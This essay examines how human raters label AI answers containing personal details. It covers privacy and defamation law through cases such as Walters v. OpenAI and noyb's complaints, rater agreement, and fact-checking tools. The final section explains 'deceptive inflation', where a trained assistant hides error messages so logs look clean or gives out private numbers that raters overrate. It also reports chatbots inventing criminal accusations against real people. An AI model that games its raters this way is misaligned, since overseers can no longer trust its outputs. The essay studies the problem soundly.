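Readers may be sure that an answer is about N. without knowing whether it is true. If N. really paid a fine for false billing, N. might complain that the assistant exposed it, and if there was no fine, that the assistant made it up. The law treats these as different wrongs, and N. can bring some claims in only one of the two cases.

### Which claims depend on truth

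EU data protection law covers both true and false statements about a person. noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can't correct it* (2024) explains that Article 5 of the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, and Article 16 lets people have inaccurate data corrected. Neither rule would have any effect if false statements about a person did not count as personal data. A false statement about N. therefore falls under the GDPR, and it may also breach the accuracy requirement.

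US law has separate claims for true and false statements. Public disclosure of private facts, a tort (civil wrong), concerns true information that somebody had good reason to keep private. If the fine never happened, there was no private fact to disclose. Defamation and false light, a related tort concerning offensive misrepresentation, both require the statement to be false. Some states also ban doxing, which means publishing someone's contact details so that others can harass them. These laws generally depend on whether the address or number works, and usually on intent. An assistant that answers a question about N. presumably has no such intent, though the user might.

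A false statement is not automatically defamatory. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court lists five things a claimant in that state must show: the statement is defamatory, it reached a third party, it refers to the claimant, the third party understood its defamatory character, and the claimant was injured. A public figure must also prove "actual malice", which in US law means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

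The table below sorts the five possible histories of N.'s answer by whether the statement is true and whether anyone can identify the person. It covers only the claims described above, and each claim has further conditions.

| The statement is | Someone can identify the person | Nobody can identify the person |
|---|---|---|
| True | GDPR, private facts, and doxing laws if somebody means harm. Histories: copied, guessed correctly, and namesake (for the namesake) | Normally no claim. Histories: copied, guessed correctly or namesake, if the answer leaves out enough detail |
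| False | GDPR with its duty of accuracy, defamation, false light. Histories: both invented ones, and namesake (for N.) | Normally no claim. Histories: both invented ones, if N. does not exist |
| Unknown | GDPR in any case; the other claims depend on the missing fact. Histories: all five, as a rater sees them | Normally no claim, whatever the truth. Histories: all five, if the answer leaves out enough detail |

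The namesake history appears in two rows because the same sentence is true of the namesake and false of N. The copied history belongs in the top row only if the original page was accurate.

The stranger who gets N.'s phone calls doesn't fit the table well. The answer contains no accusation against the stranger, so defamation law does not help. The number works, but nobody meant to expose its owner. The GDPR may be the stranger's best chance, if the calls affect them enough to make the number personal data.

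A rater who knows only what is on the screen is in the bottom row. If the answer gives a full name, a town and an occupation, the rater can fairly safely say that it contains personal data, assuming the person exists, whether or not the fine happened. But the rater would need to know whether the fine happened to say which wrong the assistant has done to N.

### A wrong birth date

In April 2024, noyb complained to Austria's data protection authority that ChatGPT had repeatedly given a wrong date of birth for a public figure. The complaint did not name him, but Fortune's *Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI hallucinations* (2024) reports that Max Schrems, the privacy campaigner who founded noyb, confirmed he was the public figure.

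Schrems had asked OpenAI to correct or erase the date. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date, and that it could block it for prompts containing his name only by blocking all other information about him too. noyb also complained that OpenAI had not told him what data it held about him or where the data came from, which Article 15 gives people a right to know.

A rater would probably have found nothing wrong with that answer. Encyclopedias list the birth dates of public figures, and a wrong date looks the same as a right one. A wrong date would not normally damage anyone's reputation, so defamation law would offer little help. It still gave Schrems grounds for a complaint under the GDPR, because the duty of accuracy also covers errors that don't harm a person's reputation.

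For a private person, the correct birth date might well be more harmful than a wrong one, since banks and other companies use birth dates to check who somebody is. Replacing a wrong date with the right one would then fix the inaccuracy but create a privacy problem. noyb's suggestion that ChatGPT should have told users it did not have the necessary data avoids this.

The complaint has moved slowly. According to noyb's case log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, the Austrian authority tried to settle it in May 2024. OpenAI then answered the request for access, but noyb considered the answer incomplete. In September 2024 the Austrian authority concluded that it was not solely responsible for the case. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises OpenAI's European subsidiary, passed the complaint to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025. The log still listed the case as pending 19 months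 after noyb filed it.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission has closed another complaint against OpenAI, from a person in the Netherlands who wanted to see their data. According to the commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025), OpenAI explained that this is difficult because its training data has no index of people and does not link information to identities. The company can search the data for a specific identifier, such as an email address, but would miss other mentions of the person. It searched for the complainant's address, found nothing, and promised to filter their verified details out of future training data. The regulator treated the matter as settled when the complainant did not reply, so the case produced no ruling on accuracy.

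Such a filter would do little about a birth date the model had made up, and it might even remove a correct date, leaving the model to guess.

### A correct family and an invented murder

The second complaint concerns a much more serious falsehood. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he was the father of two boys, aged 7 and 10, who had died in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020, and that a court had convicted him of murdering them and trying to murder his third son. It also said that he had been sentenced to 21 years in prison and that the case had shocked the country.

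None of this happened. Nobody has ever accused Holmen of a crime, according to noyb (2025), which complained on his behalf to Norway's data protection authority that March. But Trondheim really is his home town, he does have three sons, and the age gap between the boys in the story is similar to a real one in his family.

The complaint does not establish whether the model had information about him or matched the details by luck. Suppose one Norwegian in 25 lives in Trondheim, and one father in 50 has exactly three children, all boys. An invented story would then match a random Norwegian father on both points about once in 1,250 attempts. Luck is more likely than that figure suggests, because noyb noticed these matches only after reading the answer, and other details could have matched instead. A model that writes about someone with a Norwegian name will also tend to choose a large Norwegian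 city.

The correct details help to identify Holmen, although his full name probably helps more. They also make the story more believable. A neighbour who knows that he comes from Trondheim and has three sons would recognise both facts in the answer and might wonder whether the rest is true.

One label cannot describe the answer, as removing different parts of it shows. Without the murders, the answer would correctly give a private man's home town and family details. Some raters would call that a minor privacy violation, and others would see no problem. Without the home town and the number of children, it would still accuse a named man of killing his sons. Without his name, it would be a horrible story that, as far as anyone knows, fits nobody. A rater who ticks "privacy violation" for the full answer might mean the family details, the accusation or both, and the developer could not tell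 which.

In Holmen's complaint, noyb relies only on the duty of accuracy in Article 5(1)(d), arguing that OpenAI should have taken every reasonable step to keep the output correct. It asks the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and to fine-tune the model (train it further) so that it produces accurate results about Holmen, and it suggests a fine. Although the complaint went to a privacy regulator and concerns one of the worst answers on record, it does not object to the family details or claim that the assistant revealed anything private.

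*Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children* reports OpenAI's statement to the BBC that the complaint concerned a version of ChatGPT that had since gained online search, which OpenAI said improves accuracy. noyb accepts that a repeat may now be less likely but notes that the old conversation still exists. Search also makes the rater's job harder, because news sites have covered the complaint and an assistant can now truthfully report that ChatGPT once invented a murder conviction for Holmen. A rater who notices only the name and the crime would mark down this accurate report as well as the original falsehood.

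The Irish regulator has taken the lead in this case too, although noyb had argued that Norway's regulator had jurisdiction because OpenAI made the important decisions in the United States. In late 2026, about 20 months after the filing, noyb still listed the case as pending, and the last event in its log was from June 2025. An article from the Cross-Border Data Forum says that final decisions about ChatGPT's launch period are lacking more widely, and suggests that the transfer of cases to Ireland may be one reason. No European authority has ruled on either of noyb's complaints, and it remains unsettled how accurate the GDPR requires a language model to be.

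### The radio host who lost

An American court has ruled on a false accusation by ChatGPT, and the man accused, Mark Walters, lost. Walters hosts radio programmes about gun rights. In 2023 a journalist, Fred Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT replied that the lawsuit accused Walters, as the foundation's treasurer and chief financial officer, of embezzling its money. Walters was not a party to the lawsuit, which did not concern any embezzlement by him.

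On 19 May 2025, Judge Tracie Cason of the Superior Court of Gwinnett County, Georgia, granted summary judgment to OpenAI, deciding the case on the evidence without a trial. Haynes Boone identifies three independent reasons for the ruling.

The judge first held that the answer had no defamatory meaning, because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken it as fact. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up, and he had seen OpenAI's warnings. The lawsuit was also more recent than the model's training data. Riehl found within 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

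The judge also found that OpenAI was not at fault. Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* quotes her view that a publisher is not negligent merely because it knows it can make mistakes. Walters had argued that OpenAI should not have released a product that it knew would invent things. She replied that such a rule would make a developer liable for every error, however careful the developer had been. As a public figure, Walters also needed to prove actual malice, but he didn't challenge OpenAI's expert testimony about the company's efforts to reduce errors.

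The third reason was damages. Walters conceded that the answer had not harmed him, and he could not get punitive damages, which punish the defendant, because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) reports that when Riehl gave ChatGPT a link to the lawsuit, it replied that it was not connected to the internet and could not read documents, and that it produced the summary only after he kept trying. A rater who saw the whole conversation, rather than only the last answer, would therefore have had good reason to think the summary was invented, even without knowing anything about Walters.

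The case is a poor guide to what would happen to N. Unlike Walters, N. is not a public figure, so N. would probably have to show only negligence. A patient who asks about a dentist may never have caught an assistant inventing things, and N. could point to lost patients. Goldman thinks Walters's case was so weak that it offers only limited lessons. He adds that if warnings about errors are enough to rule out defamation, hardly any such lawsuit can succeed. He also expects OpenAI to meet any standard based on industry practice, because a company of its size largely sets that practice.

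The ruling shows that a false, damaging statement about an identifiable person might not be defamation. The outcome depended on who read the answer, how well known Walters was, what OpenAI had done to prevent errors, and whether anyone was harmed. None of these facts is in the sentence a rater has to label.

### Lawsuits since then

The conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Google in Delaware in October 2025. He lists 22 answers that Google's AI tools gave between August and October of that year, which falsely linked him to sexual assault, a shooting and the 2021 attack on the US Capitol, among other things. He alleges that the sources the tools gave for these claims were fabricated too. He had brought a similar case against Meta but later dropped it, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

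On 24 July 2026, Judge Adams refused Google's request to dismiss the case. At this stage a Delaware court accepts the claimant's allegations and asks only whether the claim could conceivably succeed, so she did not find that Google had defamed anyone. Google had not argued that the statements were true, and it accepted, for the purposes of its request, that an AI system's output can be defamatory.

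Google relied heavily on the Walters decision. Adams replied that the Georgia court ruled after both sides had gathered evidence, whereas she had no record of which warnings Google's users had seen. Delaware law also does not require a reader to have believed the statement, so Riehl's disbelief would count for less if a Delaware court heard a case like Walters's.

The two cases also differ in what the developer knew. Starbuck says he complained publicly about Google's chatbot in December 2023 and February 2024, and that Google's lawyers received written notices from him in July and August 2025, before any of the 22 answers. Adams held that these notices could support a finding of actual malice, even though she had not seen their exact contents.

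Other parts of his case look weaker. Starbuck says that Google's AI admitted giving false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and being deliberately biased against him. Google objected that he was asking the court to believe a chatbot that he accused of constantly making things up. The objection is a good one, because a language model normally has no access to usage records and can invent a precise number as easily as an accusation. Adams only had to decide whether the figure was possible. She left its accuracy, along with the effect of Google's warnings, for a later stage.

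A German court has gone further than either American judge. According to MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026), the court held Google legally liable for false claims in AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in Google's search results. Google was challenging the ruling in June 2026.

Raters' labels could matter in a dispute about what a developer knew. If several raters had marked answers about Starbuck as false accusations, his lawyers would presumably want to see those labels. The label "privacy violation" would be much weaker evidence, because it would not show that anyone had thought the statements were false. Even a "false accusation" label would help him only if it reached the people responsible for the output because, as Adams notes, a claimant has to prove that particular people in an organisation acted with actual malice.

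In both American lawsuits and both of noyb's complaints, the easiest question was whether the statement was true. Schrems knows when he was born, and Holmen knows that his sons are alive. The disputes are about responsibility, harm and what counts as a reasonable effort. Raters find the question of truth hardest because they have to judge the answer without the one person who could immediately say whether it is true.

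### Whether noticing a risk is enough

A developer might reply that raters only have to notice that an answer about Holmen could hurt somebody, and a single box is enough for that. Lawyers or specialists can decide later whether the answer is defamation or a breach of the GDPR. Raters would also be faster and probably more consistent if they didn't have to choose between legal categories that even courts find difficult.

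This is a reasonable defence of the box as a way to send answers on for review. Any rater would notice the answer about Holmen, and a reviewer could then check the conviction in news archives and court records. The defence is weaker when nobody reviews the answer and the tick becomes the final label, because the tick does not distinguish between problems that need different fixes. The developer has to make the assistant withhold a correct but private phone number, whereas a false conviction requires the assistant to check the claim or admit that it doesn't know.

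Whether raters notice a risk also depends on how an answer looks. They would have passed the wrong birth date and the private number that Gemini presented as PayBox's helpline, because neither looks harmful. But an accurate report of a politician's fraud conviction names a real person and damages their reputation, so a cautious rater might mark it down even though voters have good reason to want it.

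With two boxes, a rater would record more without having to establish any facts. The rater would tick the first if a detail could hurt someone if true, and the second if it could hurt someone if false. N.'s mobile number gets both ticks, the second because a wrong number may belong to a stranger. The fine gets the second tick, and perhaps the first if it was never public. Holmen's murder conviction clearly gets the second, while his home town and sons get the first, if either. A reviewer would then know which facts to check. The wrong birth date of a public figure would still get no tick, although it led to a complaint under the GDPR.

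## How well raters judge, and what checking can settle

A rater can tick a box for "could hurt someone if false" without knowing anything about N., but a developer still needs to know how well raters make such judgements. The most direct test would be to show people AI answers in which some personal details are real, some invented and some true of a namesake, and ask them to sort the details. Nobody seems to have published such a study, perhaps partly because researchers would have to show private facts about real people to many strangers.

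*The Personalization Mirage* (2026) includes a fairly close test, which looks at what AI models claim about users they know little about. An annotator sorted 400 claims into four groups: grounded in known facts, reasonably inferred, inferred from a stereotype, or fabricated. The annotator saw the user's request and three facts about the user, which is much more than a rater knows about N. The users were test personas whose other attributes were hidden from the annotator, so "fabricated" could only mean that nothing on the screen supported the claim. Because there was only one annotator, the test cannot show whether two people would sort the claims alike.

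Other studies each cover a part of the rater's task.

### How far people agree on what is private

In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?*, Meisenbacher, Klymenko and Matthes (2025) asked 677 people from 45 countries to rate texts from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely private). The 250 texts included product reviews, tweets, Enron emails, medical questions and anonymous confessions. Each person rated 20 texts, so each text got about 55 ratings. Humans wrote all the texts, so the study does not test whether raters can tell when a model has made something up.

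The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the raters' disagreement with what chance would produce:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and random rating scores about 0. The participants scored 0.39, so their disagreement was 61% of what chance would produce. The average for pairs of participants was higher, at 0.54, but that figure is not very reliable because two people with 20 texts each shared only about 1.6 texts on average.

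The participants' explanations suggest why they disagreed. Some looked for names, places and employers, some judged by topic and considered mental health more private than a restaurant review, and others imagined how embarrassed the writer would be. One participant wrote, "If you cannot identify the person, I always chose harmless". That person would give an anonymous confession a 1, while someone who judged by topic might give it a 5. Reading more carefully would not make these two raters agree, because they are answering different questions. In N.'s case, a rater looking for identifiers would object to the mobile number, and one judging by topic would object to the fine.

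On average, topic seems to have affected the ratings more than names did. The confessions got a mean rating of 3.3 and the Enron emails 2.5, although work emails usually contain more names.

Meisenbacher and colleagues also had 13 language models rate the same texts. When the models used the same five-point scale as the human participants, their agreement with one another had an alpha of 0.58. Commercial models agreed much more closely (0.84), and the three from OpenAI agreed almost perfectly (0.98). The models' average rating was slightly higher than people's (2.6 versus 2.4). The larger models matched the average human rating well, but they matched individual people's ratings much less well.

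The researchers conclude that language models can represent the general human view of privacy, but not the variety of individual views. That seems fair, though the comparison somewhat favors the models. Averaging 55 ratings cancels out individual quirks, so one person's ratings would probably also match the average better than they match another person's. OpenAI's models may also agree closely because they were trained similarly, in which case they would share mistakes. A developer who replaced the raters with such models would get more consistent labels, but the models would have no more information than the raters about whose phone number is in the answer.

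Training data rarely has 55 opinions on each text. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic paid 324 crowdworkers to provoke an AI assistant into bad behaviour. At each turn, the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. The researchers left "harmful" undefined because they considered it complex and subjective. They then trained a reward model on the workers' choices. About 50 of the workers produced roughly 80% of the 38,961 attacks. If most of those 50 people judged privacy by topic, the reward model would probably learn to do so too.

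### Checking facts against a source

People agree much better when they can compare an answer with a source. For *RAGTruth* (2024), annotators with relevant degrees read the text an AI model had worked from and marked the parts of its response that the text did not support. Two annotators agreed in 91.8% of cases on whether a response contained anything unsupported, and in 78.8% on which passages were unsupported.

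In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) tested a task closer to checking an answer about N. They introduced the accuracy measure that Chiang and Lee later corrected, and applied it to biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages, written by three AI systems of the time. Freelancers labelled each fact as supported, not supported or irrelevant. For a tenth of the data, two freelancers labelled each fact. They agreed on 96% of the labels for InstructGPT, 90% for ChatGPT and 88% for PerplexityAI, an assistant that searches the web.

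Some of that agreement is luck. About 58% of ChatGPT's facts got the label "supported", 32% "not supported" and 10% "irrelevant". Two people who handed out labels at random in those proportions would agree 45% of the time. The agreement beyond chance is then

(0.90 − 0.45) / (1 − 0.45) = 0.82

This is not exactly the same statistic as the 0.39 for privacy ratings, and three labels are easier to agree on than five grades. The gap is still large, probably because a Wikipedia page gives both people the same thing to check against.

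Two raters can agree and still both be wrong. Min and colleagues re-examined 30 facts from PerplexityAI that the freelancers had labeled "not supported". The freelancers were wrong in three cases, typically because the information was on a Wikipedia page other than the person's own. In another case, Wikipedia contradicted itself.

In seven of the 30 cases, the evidence against a fact was mostly that Wikipedia did not mention it. One biography credited the actress Julia Faye with a role in the film *Cleopatra*, but neither her page nor the film's page mentioned the other. That is good evidence against the role, because such pages normally list film roles. A missing mention would be poor evidence against N.'s fine, because nobody keeps a comparable page on a small-town dentist.

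The answers that most need checking may also be the hardest to check. In one test, 80% of ChatGPT's claims about the best-known people were supported, compared with 16% for the most obscure. Newer models make fewer such mistakes, but N. is more obscure than anyone in that test.

In *HalluEntity*, Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025) looked at where in a sentence errors occur. They took 157 ChatGPT biographies with fact labels from that earlier project, had GPT-4o transfer the labels to the matching words and phrases, and corrected the result by hand. This gave 18,785 labelled words and phrases, 15% of them marked as wrong. Any mistakes in the earlier fact-check probably remain in these labels.

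In a sentence, 9% of the first six words were wrong, compared with 36% of the last six. Numbers were wrong 36% of the time and people's names only 13%, probably because the user's request already contained the name. A rater with little time should therefore check the dates and figures at the end of a sentence first.

### What a web search can settle

A search engine, the tool a rater is most likely to have, works well for long passages. Nasr and colleagues found more than twice as many copied outputs by searching Google as by searching their nine-terabyte collection. They entered each output in 50-token pieces and counted a piece as memorized if some page contained it almost word for word.

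A phone number is less informative. If the rater finds N.'s number on the practice's website, the number is public and very likely N.'s. The rater can then apply a rule that forbids only nonpublic information, but the match does not show that the model learned the number from that page.

A search can also seem to confirm a false accusation. Magnussen and Böhme's *Personal Data Accuracy is a Blind Spot in LLM Privacy Research* describes the case of Martin Bernklau, a German journalist who reports on court cases. In August 2024, Microsoft's Bing Copilot stated that he had faced charges of child abuse and had confessed in court. It also gave his phone number and home address. The crimes came from cases he had covered. N.'s answer might likewise combine working contact details with a false accusation.

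A rater who searched for Bernklau's name and the crime would probably find his own articles, which contain both. A rater who only glanced at the results could take them as confirmation, but reading an article would show that he wrote it. Magnussen and Böhme sort inaccurate statements about people into eight kinds: fact, role, relation, identity, time, location, context and inference. Bernklau's case looks like an error of role, which is easy to miss in a list of search results.

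In response, a filter stopped Copilot from using Bernklau's name at all. The filter spares the developer from checking individual statements about him, but it also keeps users from finding his journalism through Copilot.

### Looking in the training data

Searching the training data is the most direct way to find out whether a model could have copied a detail. Nasr and colleagues did this with a suffix array, which lists every position in the text in alphabetical order of the characters that follow it. To find a phone number, the program compares it with the middle entry, discards the half of the list that cannot contain it, and repeats. Searching nine trillion positions this way takes only about 43 comparisons.

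If the number is on the source page, the surrounding text may show whose it is, which also helps identify the person the answer describes. The lookup does not show whether the page was right or whether the number still works.

Outsiders can search a model's training data only if it is public. ChatGPT's is not, so the researchers searched a substitute collection. Finding no match there proves little, because they estimated that doubling the collection's size might uncover another 20% of copied text.

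Developers are better placed to check. OpenAI can search its training data for an exact email address, so it could presumably do the same for a phone number in an answer and give raters the result.

A membership test estimates whether a text was in the training data without looking for it there. The test that Nasr and colleagues used compares how surprising the model finds a text, called its perplexity, with how far an ordinary compression program can shrink it:

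score = perplexity of the text / size of the text after compression

Repetitive text is easy for both, so it does not stand out. A low score means the model predicts a text easily even though it is not repetitive, which suggests that the text was in its training data.

The researchers tried this on the outputs they had searched for by hand. Calling every output a copy would be right about 30% of the time. They report that the score can separate copied text from new text with high precision. But the test only gives a probability for a text, not information about a person, and similar methods did little better than guessing on email addresses.

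### Detectors that recognise names and numbers

Developers can also use software to mark strings that look like personal data. Magnussen and Böhme point out that such tools can find a phone number in a text but cannot determine whether it belongs to a person or a business, the distinction that mattered in the PayBox case.

Names are harder to find than numbers because they have no fixed format. In *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 real names that differ by one letter from the name of a place, organisation, disease, bacterium or mineral. The surname Adomite, for example, resembles the mineral adamite. They put the names into two-sentence texts that would make sense with either meaning, such as one about finding "traces of Adomite" at a work site. They then tested whether ten language models and two specialised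 tools could find the people's names.

When the researchers used common American first names in the same texts, 11 of the 12 systems found at least 96% of them. No system averaged more than about 80% on the ambiguous names. GPT-4o found 98% of the common names, 57% of the ambiguous ones, and 10% of those that resembled minerals. These models' successors may do better, but a developer would need to test them before relying on them.

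The researchers also gave the texts to 22 volunteers:

| What was in the text | Share that volunteers took for a person's name |
|---|---|
| Ambiguous names that models often got wrong | 54% |
| Common first names | 79% |
| Names of things that are not people | 40% |

Nearly two-thirds of the volunteers said they relied more on the surrounding text than on the name itself. They had no training for the task, some may not have been native English speakers, and the texts were deliberately ambiguous, so professional raters would probably do better on ordinary answers. Pham and colleagues also argue that people rarely overlook a proper name, whereas models often do. Overlooking a name is worse than mistaking it for something else, because a filter may still remove a surname it has mistaken for a place.

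Instructions in the text can mislead a model too. Clio is Anthropic's tool for summarising users' conversations without revealing who is in them. In the conversations used to test it, the user asked the assistant to paraphrase a text. When the user also asked the assistant to keep the name intact, the share of Clio's summaries that revealed an ambiguous name rose from 3.9% to 18.2%. Clio's model apparently followed the request, which was meant for the assistant.

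Even a detector that made none of these mistakes would show only that the answer contains a personal name. It could detect N.'s name without any evidence that N. exists.

### Detectors that look for inventions

Other tools try to detect whether a model's answer is made up, for example by looking at the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers. A model should put most of the probability on one birth date if it has learned that date, and spread it over many if it hasn't.

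Yeh and colleagues tested five scores based on this idea, using 17 language models. The simplest scores flagged too many correct details, because a model's uncertainty can also come from the choice of wording, and because names and other specific details are hard to predict even when they are right. Scores that took the surrounding text into account did better. But in biographies with few errors, all the methods scored only about 0.2 out of 1 on a measure that combines how many errors a method finds with how many of its flags are right.

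Newer tools do better on the same biographies. *Enoki* (2026) presents a program that extracts individual facts from a text and verifies them. Given one wrong detail and one right one, the program ranks the wrong one as more suspicious 79.7% of the time, compared with 77.6% when GPT-5.2 is asked to find the errors and 50% for random guessing.

A score of about 80% still means many false alarms. For example, a detector with that score might catch 70% of the wrong details and wrongly flag 25% of the right ones. An average biography in this collection has 120 labelled details, 18 of them wrong. The detector would flag about 13 of those and about 26 correct ones, so about two out of three flags would be mistaken. The flags could help a rater decide what to look up, but they would be too unreliable to serve as final labels.

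Developers can also examine the model's internal activity. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) describes probes, small classifiers that use this activity to score how likely each token is to be part of an invention. The published examples show the scores as highlights on the answer, with stronger colour for higher scores. A rater could use such highlights without a search engine.

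High scores on the digits of N.'s phone number would suggest that the model had invented it, though not that the number was harmless.

The table shows what each method contributes to the five questions behind the label.

| Method | Does anyone fit? | Which person? | Where is it from? | Can someone identify the person? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Yes, if the person is online | Sometimes | A hint, stronger for long passages | Shows some of what others could find | Only for published facts |
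| Search of the training data | Sometimes | Sometimes, from the surrounding text | The best evidence | Shows what the developer could find | No |
| Membership test | No | No | A probability | No | No |
| Name and number detector | No | No | No | Finds only obvious identifiers | No |
| Invention detector or probe | No | No | A hint | No | A hint |
| Contacting the person | Yes, if they reply | Usually | No | Partly | Usually |

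### What checking costs

Participants in the privacy survey spent about 50 seconds on each text. Min and colleagues paid about $4 to have a biography checked against Wikipedia. At their rate of $15 to $25 an hour, that is 10 to 16 minutes of work, or 11 to 18 times as long as the survey participants spent on a text.

The InstructGPT reward model was trained on about 33,000 prompts with four to nine answers each, or 132,000 to 297,000 answers. Checking all of them at $4 each would cost between $528,000 and $1.2 million. But most answers do not describe a private person. If one in 50 does, checking only those would cost between $11,000 and $24,000, which a large developer could easily afford.

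Money is not the main obstacle. A rater could spend an hour checking whether N. was fined and still not know, because Magnussen and Böhme are right that personal data is often hard to verify.

Searching can even lead raters to mark the wrong phone numbers as violations. Suppose raters see 200 numbers, of which 100 are invented, 70 are real and advertised, and 30 are real and private. A search finds 63 of the advertised numbers and none of the others. Raters who treat a number as real only if they can find it would mark those 63, whose owners want people to have them, and miss all 30 private ones. If the raters instead marked every number they could not find, they would catch the 30 private numbers, but also mark 100 invented ones and seven advertised ones. Fewer than a quarter of the numbers they marked would be real and private, although some of the invented ones might belong to strangers.

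Checking also uses N.'s data again. Article 4(2) of the GDPR defines processing to include retrieving and consulting information, so a developer whose raters look up N. needs a legal basis for doing so. The search company also receives N.'s name, perhaps together with the words "false billing". If three raters check the same answer, this happens three times. If they record what they find, the developer will also have a new note about N.

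Replacing the raters with an AI model does not avoid this problem. Meisenbacher and colleagues estimate that all their models' ratings cost less than $20, compared with £2,031 for the human ratings. But they warn that using a model to judge non-public texts may mean sending them to an outside company. A developer that uses its own model avoids that transfer, but the model still has to process the text.

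Calling the number would be the quickest way to find out whether it reaches N., but the call is the kind of intrusion the privacy label is supposed to prevent. Fernando would have had to deal with a call from one more stranger. If the rater asked about the fine and the number belonged to somebody else, that person would learn of an accusation against N. that may be false.

Developers could reduce the intrusion by letting software do the lookup and showing raters only how many public pages contain the number. Fewer people would then see N.'s details. But a count of three could mean the practice's website and two business directories, or three copies of a leaked customer list, and a rater would have to open the pages to find out which.

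## What the labels teach the model

Most raters will not use any of these methods to check N.'s phone number. They will read the answer and guess, and the developer will then train the assistant on that guess as if it were a fact about N. Simple algebra shows what the assistant can learn from these guesses.

### Labels that depend only on the text

Let x be what a rater can take in from a prompt and an answer: the wording, the names, and the presence of a string formatted as a mobile number. The digits mean nothing to the rater, so two answers that differ only in their digits have the same x. Let h be the hidden status of the number, which might be advertised, private or invented. Let y be the label, 1 for "privacy violation" and 0 for "no violation".

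A rater who cannot find out h gives labels that do not depend on it:

P(y = 1 | x, h) = P(y = 1 | x)

Raters may still disagree about the same x, but among answers that look the same, private numbers will not get the label 1 more often than advertised numbers.

The reward model has to predict y. If 70 out of 100 answers that look like x have the label 1, the best prediction is the average label, 0.7. Since h did not affect the labels, the average is also about 0.7 for the private numbers and the advertised numbers separately. The reward model is a language model and may have memorized N.'s number, but these labels would not train it to use that knowledge.

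Now suppose the assistant has some information about h, perhaps because it memorized N.'s number from the practice's website. Call this information z, and call the reward model's score s(x). Then

expected reward, given x and z = s(x)

If answers with a phone number score lower than answers without one, the assistant does best by always leaving the number out, and if they score higher, by always giving it. Taking z into account never improves its score.

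Better-informed raters would solve only part of the problem. Suppose specialists knew h for every answer and gave private numbers a 1 and advertised numbers a 0. A reward model that cannot distinguish the two kinds of number would still give both the same score, the average of the labels. That average would now reflect the true share of private numbers instead of the raters' guesses.

This argument covers only what these labels reward. An assistant also learns from written examples and from answers whose status a rater can see, such as when the text says a number is unlisted. It may apply what it learns from these to less obvious cases.

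There is some evidence that people label what they see. In *PrivacyEvalClaw*, Nakka, Wang and colleagues (2026) used trick prompts to ask five models for personal details about people in the Enron emails. Human annotators labelled 218 of 350 replies (62%) as disclosures, although to the researchers' knowledge the requested details were not in those emails. Some of the details could be real and come from elsewhere, but the models probably invented many of them. A majority vote of 12 safety classifiers agreed with the annotators only 51% of the time.

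### What comparisons can reveal

When raters compare two answers, developers usually model their choices with the reward model's formula, which turns the gap between two scores into a probability. It is known as the Bradley–Terry model, after the two statisticians who published it in 1952, and it normally assumes that raters know how good each answer is. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, studied what happens when they see only part of the situation. In their version, the gap is between the values a rater expects the two answers to have. For answer A, the expected value is

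V(A) = sum over every possible h of b(h | A) × v(A, h)

Here v(A, h) is the true value of answer A if the hidden status is h, and b(h | A) is the probability the rater gives to that status after reading A.

Suppose an answer with N.'s number is worth +1 if N. advertises the number and −3 if it is private, and an answer without a number is worth 0. A rater who thinks the two cases are equally likely expects the answer with the number to be worth −1, and so picks it 27% of the time. A rater who knows which case is true would pick it 73% of the time if N. advertises the number and 5% of the time if it is private.

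Lang and colleagues prove that some of what raters want can stay unknown even if the developer has unlimited comparisons and knows exactly what the raters believe. When two situations look identical to the raters, the comparisons reveal only the average of their values, weighted by the raters' beliefs. If raters think a number is equally likely to be advertised or private, and publishing it is worth +1 if advertised and −3 if private, the average is −1. Swapping the two values would suit somebody who wants private numbers published and advertised ones withheld, but it gives the same average, so the raters' choices fit both equally well. Other comparisons resolve this ambiguity in one of the paper's examples, but none can if every number looks alike to the raters.

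The paper also shows what happens if a developer ignores the problem and trains as usual. Assume that half the numbers are advertised, that the assistant knows which ones, and that raters are either sceptical or trusting:

| | Sceptical raters | Trusting raters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance they give to "advertised" | 50% | 90% |
| Value they expect from an answer with a number | −1 | +0.6 |
| Behaviour that scores best with them | Never give a number | Always give the number |
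| True average value of that behaviour | 0 | −1 |
| True average value of giving only advertised numbers | +0.5 | +0.5 |

Neither group's labels lead to the best behaviour, which is to give only the advertised numbers. An assistant trained on trusting raters' labels gives out private numbers, which those raters overrate. Lang and colleagues call this "deceptive inflation". Their main example is an assistant that hides error messages while installing software so that the user's log looks clean. The term does not imply that the model intends to deceive anyone.

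With sceptical raters, the assistant withholds advertised numbers that the raters would have underrated. This is "overjustification" as the paper defines it: giving up real value in a way that makes raters underestimate the assistant less. The name fits awkwardly because the assistant isn't justifying anything here, whereas in the paper's example it fills the log with unwanted detail to show that an installation worked. Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of the two faults occurs if and only if the behaviour that scores best with the raters is not among the truly best ones.

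The proof assumes that the assistant has full information about the situation. A real assistant often lacks the information needed to determine whether a number is private, so the +0.5 in the table is an upper limit on what better labels could achieve in this example.

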